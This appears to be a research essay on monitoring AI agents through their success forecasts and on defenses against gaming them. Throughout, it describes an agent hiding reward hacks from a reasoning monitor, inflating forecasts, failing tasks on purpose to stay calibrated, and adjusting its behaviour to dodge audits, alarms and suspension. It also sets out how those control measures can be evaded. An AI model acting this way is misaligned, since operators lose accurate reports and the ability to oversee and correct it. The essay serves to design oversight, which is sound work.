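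According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features reflect the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although it comes from one small run. Google's announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), cites the result as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

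A monitor can check each stated prediction against an outcome, which it can't do with written reasoning. But if developers rewarded an agent for small average errors, the same pressure to mislead the monitor could arise. The agent could earn the reward without becoming more reliable, either by basing its predictions on its recent success rate or by stating a 70% chance of success for every task. The operator would then see a steadier error chart but learn less from it about the agent.

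### Defenses and their limits

**Questions chosen by the operator.** An agent that chooses its own questions can get a perfect record by asking only about outcomes that are nearly certain. The operator should fix the wording and decide which tasks need a forecast. The operator can ask about success on every task and draw one extra question at random from a prepared list, so that the agent cannot plan its work around a question it knows is coming. A longer list makes the extra question harder to anticipate but gives less data on each one. With five questions on the list and fifty tasks a week, each question gets only about ten outcomes.

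The operator can also test directly whether incentives affect the agent's forecasts. It gives a copy of the agent the same task, tells the copy that its forecast won't affect who does the work, and compares the two forecasts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, fifty tasks are enough to put an average difference of ten points about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The operator doesn't need to know how the tasks turn out. But an agent that recognizes the test could give the same inflated forecast both times, and an agent that has learned to exaggerate everywhere would also show no difference.

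The separate test server described earlier prevents the agent from recording a failure as a success, but the agent could still fail on purpose to make a low forecast come true. An agent that can complete 80% of its tasks could forecast a 60% success rate, deliberately fail a quarter of the tasks it can complete, and remain perfectly calibrated. The success-rate chart would show the drop if the agent had worked normally during the baseline period, but not if it had been failing on purpose from the start.

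**Random audits.** In the Confidence Game, the agent can avoid scrutiny by stating a low chance of success, since the user then does the task herself. A random audit prevents this by having the agent attempt some of these tasks anyway. Suppose the agent states 50% on tasks that it could complete 90% of the time, and the team audits two of them a week. After five weeks, it should have succeeded on about nine of the ten audited tasks. If its stated 50% were right, the chance of nine or more successes would be about 1%. The agent must not be able to tell audits from ordinary work, or it could adjust its performance to match its forecasts.

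Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score favor honesty only if the agent has no other interest in what happens next. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that their guarantees can fail when the forecast affects a decision or the forecaster has a stake in it. Under the Brier score, stating 70% when the true probability is 50% worsens the expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, and stating 70% when it is 65% worsens it by only 0.0025. If a forecast of 70% wins the agent a task it wants, the penalty for a small exaggeration is negligible.

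Making the penalty larger creates another problem, because a guaranteed failure is easy to predict. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a success and loses *w* times its Brier score. With an honest forecast and a chance of success *q*, it expects

*q* − *wq*(1 − *q*).

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a success and loses *w* times the squared error of its forecast, which is its stated probability of success. If *w* is at most 1, an agent that forecasts honestly never lowers its expected score by raising its chance of success. With *w* = 3, an agent with a 50% chance expects −0.25 if it tries and forecasts honestly, but 0 if it predicts failure and then fails deliberately. With *w* = 1, exaggerating its chance from 50% to 70% lowers its expected score by only 0.04. No single weight removes both the incentive to fail deliberately and the incentive to exaggerate, so the forecast should affect as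 few decisions as possible.

Scoring must also cover the tasks that people take over, or the agent can avoid a bad score by declining difficult work. The weighted random audits described earlier can supply those scores.

A reference forecaster can expose forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative, as the 70% example shows. It should not share the agent's incentives, which is another reason to prefer a rule based on task types to a second copy of the same model. However, such a rule can use only the information in the log. If only the agent knows which tasks are easy and it hides this, comparing its forecasts with the reference's will not reveal it. The two may also disagree because the agent knows more than the reference, so both have to be checked against the outcomes.

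The operator should keep the chart's statistics and alarms out of the agent's training, where they could reward the agent for avoiding alarms. The operator should also hide the chart's settings from the agent, because Ramtin and colleagues prove that a chart's guarantee on detection delay weakens against a party that knows its settings. Choosing between models by their number of alarms creates a similar pressure even without training, since it favors a model that adjusts its forecasts to its recent results over one that reports what it knows. It is better to compare models by their success rates and Brier scores on the same set of tasks, using the operator's questions and independent outcomes.

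Prediction errors can never be fully separated from consequences for the agent, because an alarm without consequences would be useless. If large errors lead to suspension, an agent that tries to stay in operation has a reason to keep its errors small. That reason is weaker if the first alarm triggers extra checks instead of suspension. The checks also provide outcomes that were not selected based on the agent's forecasts.
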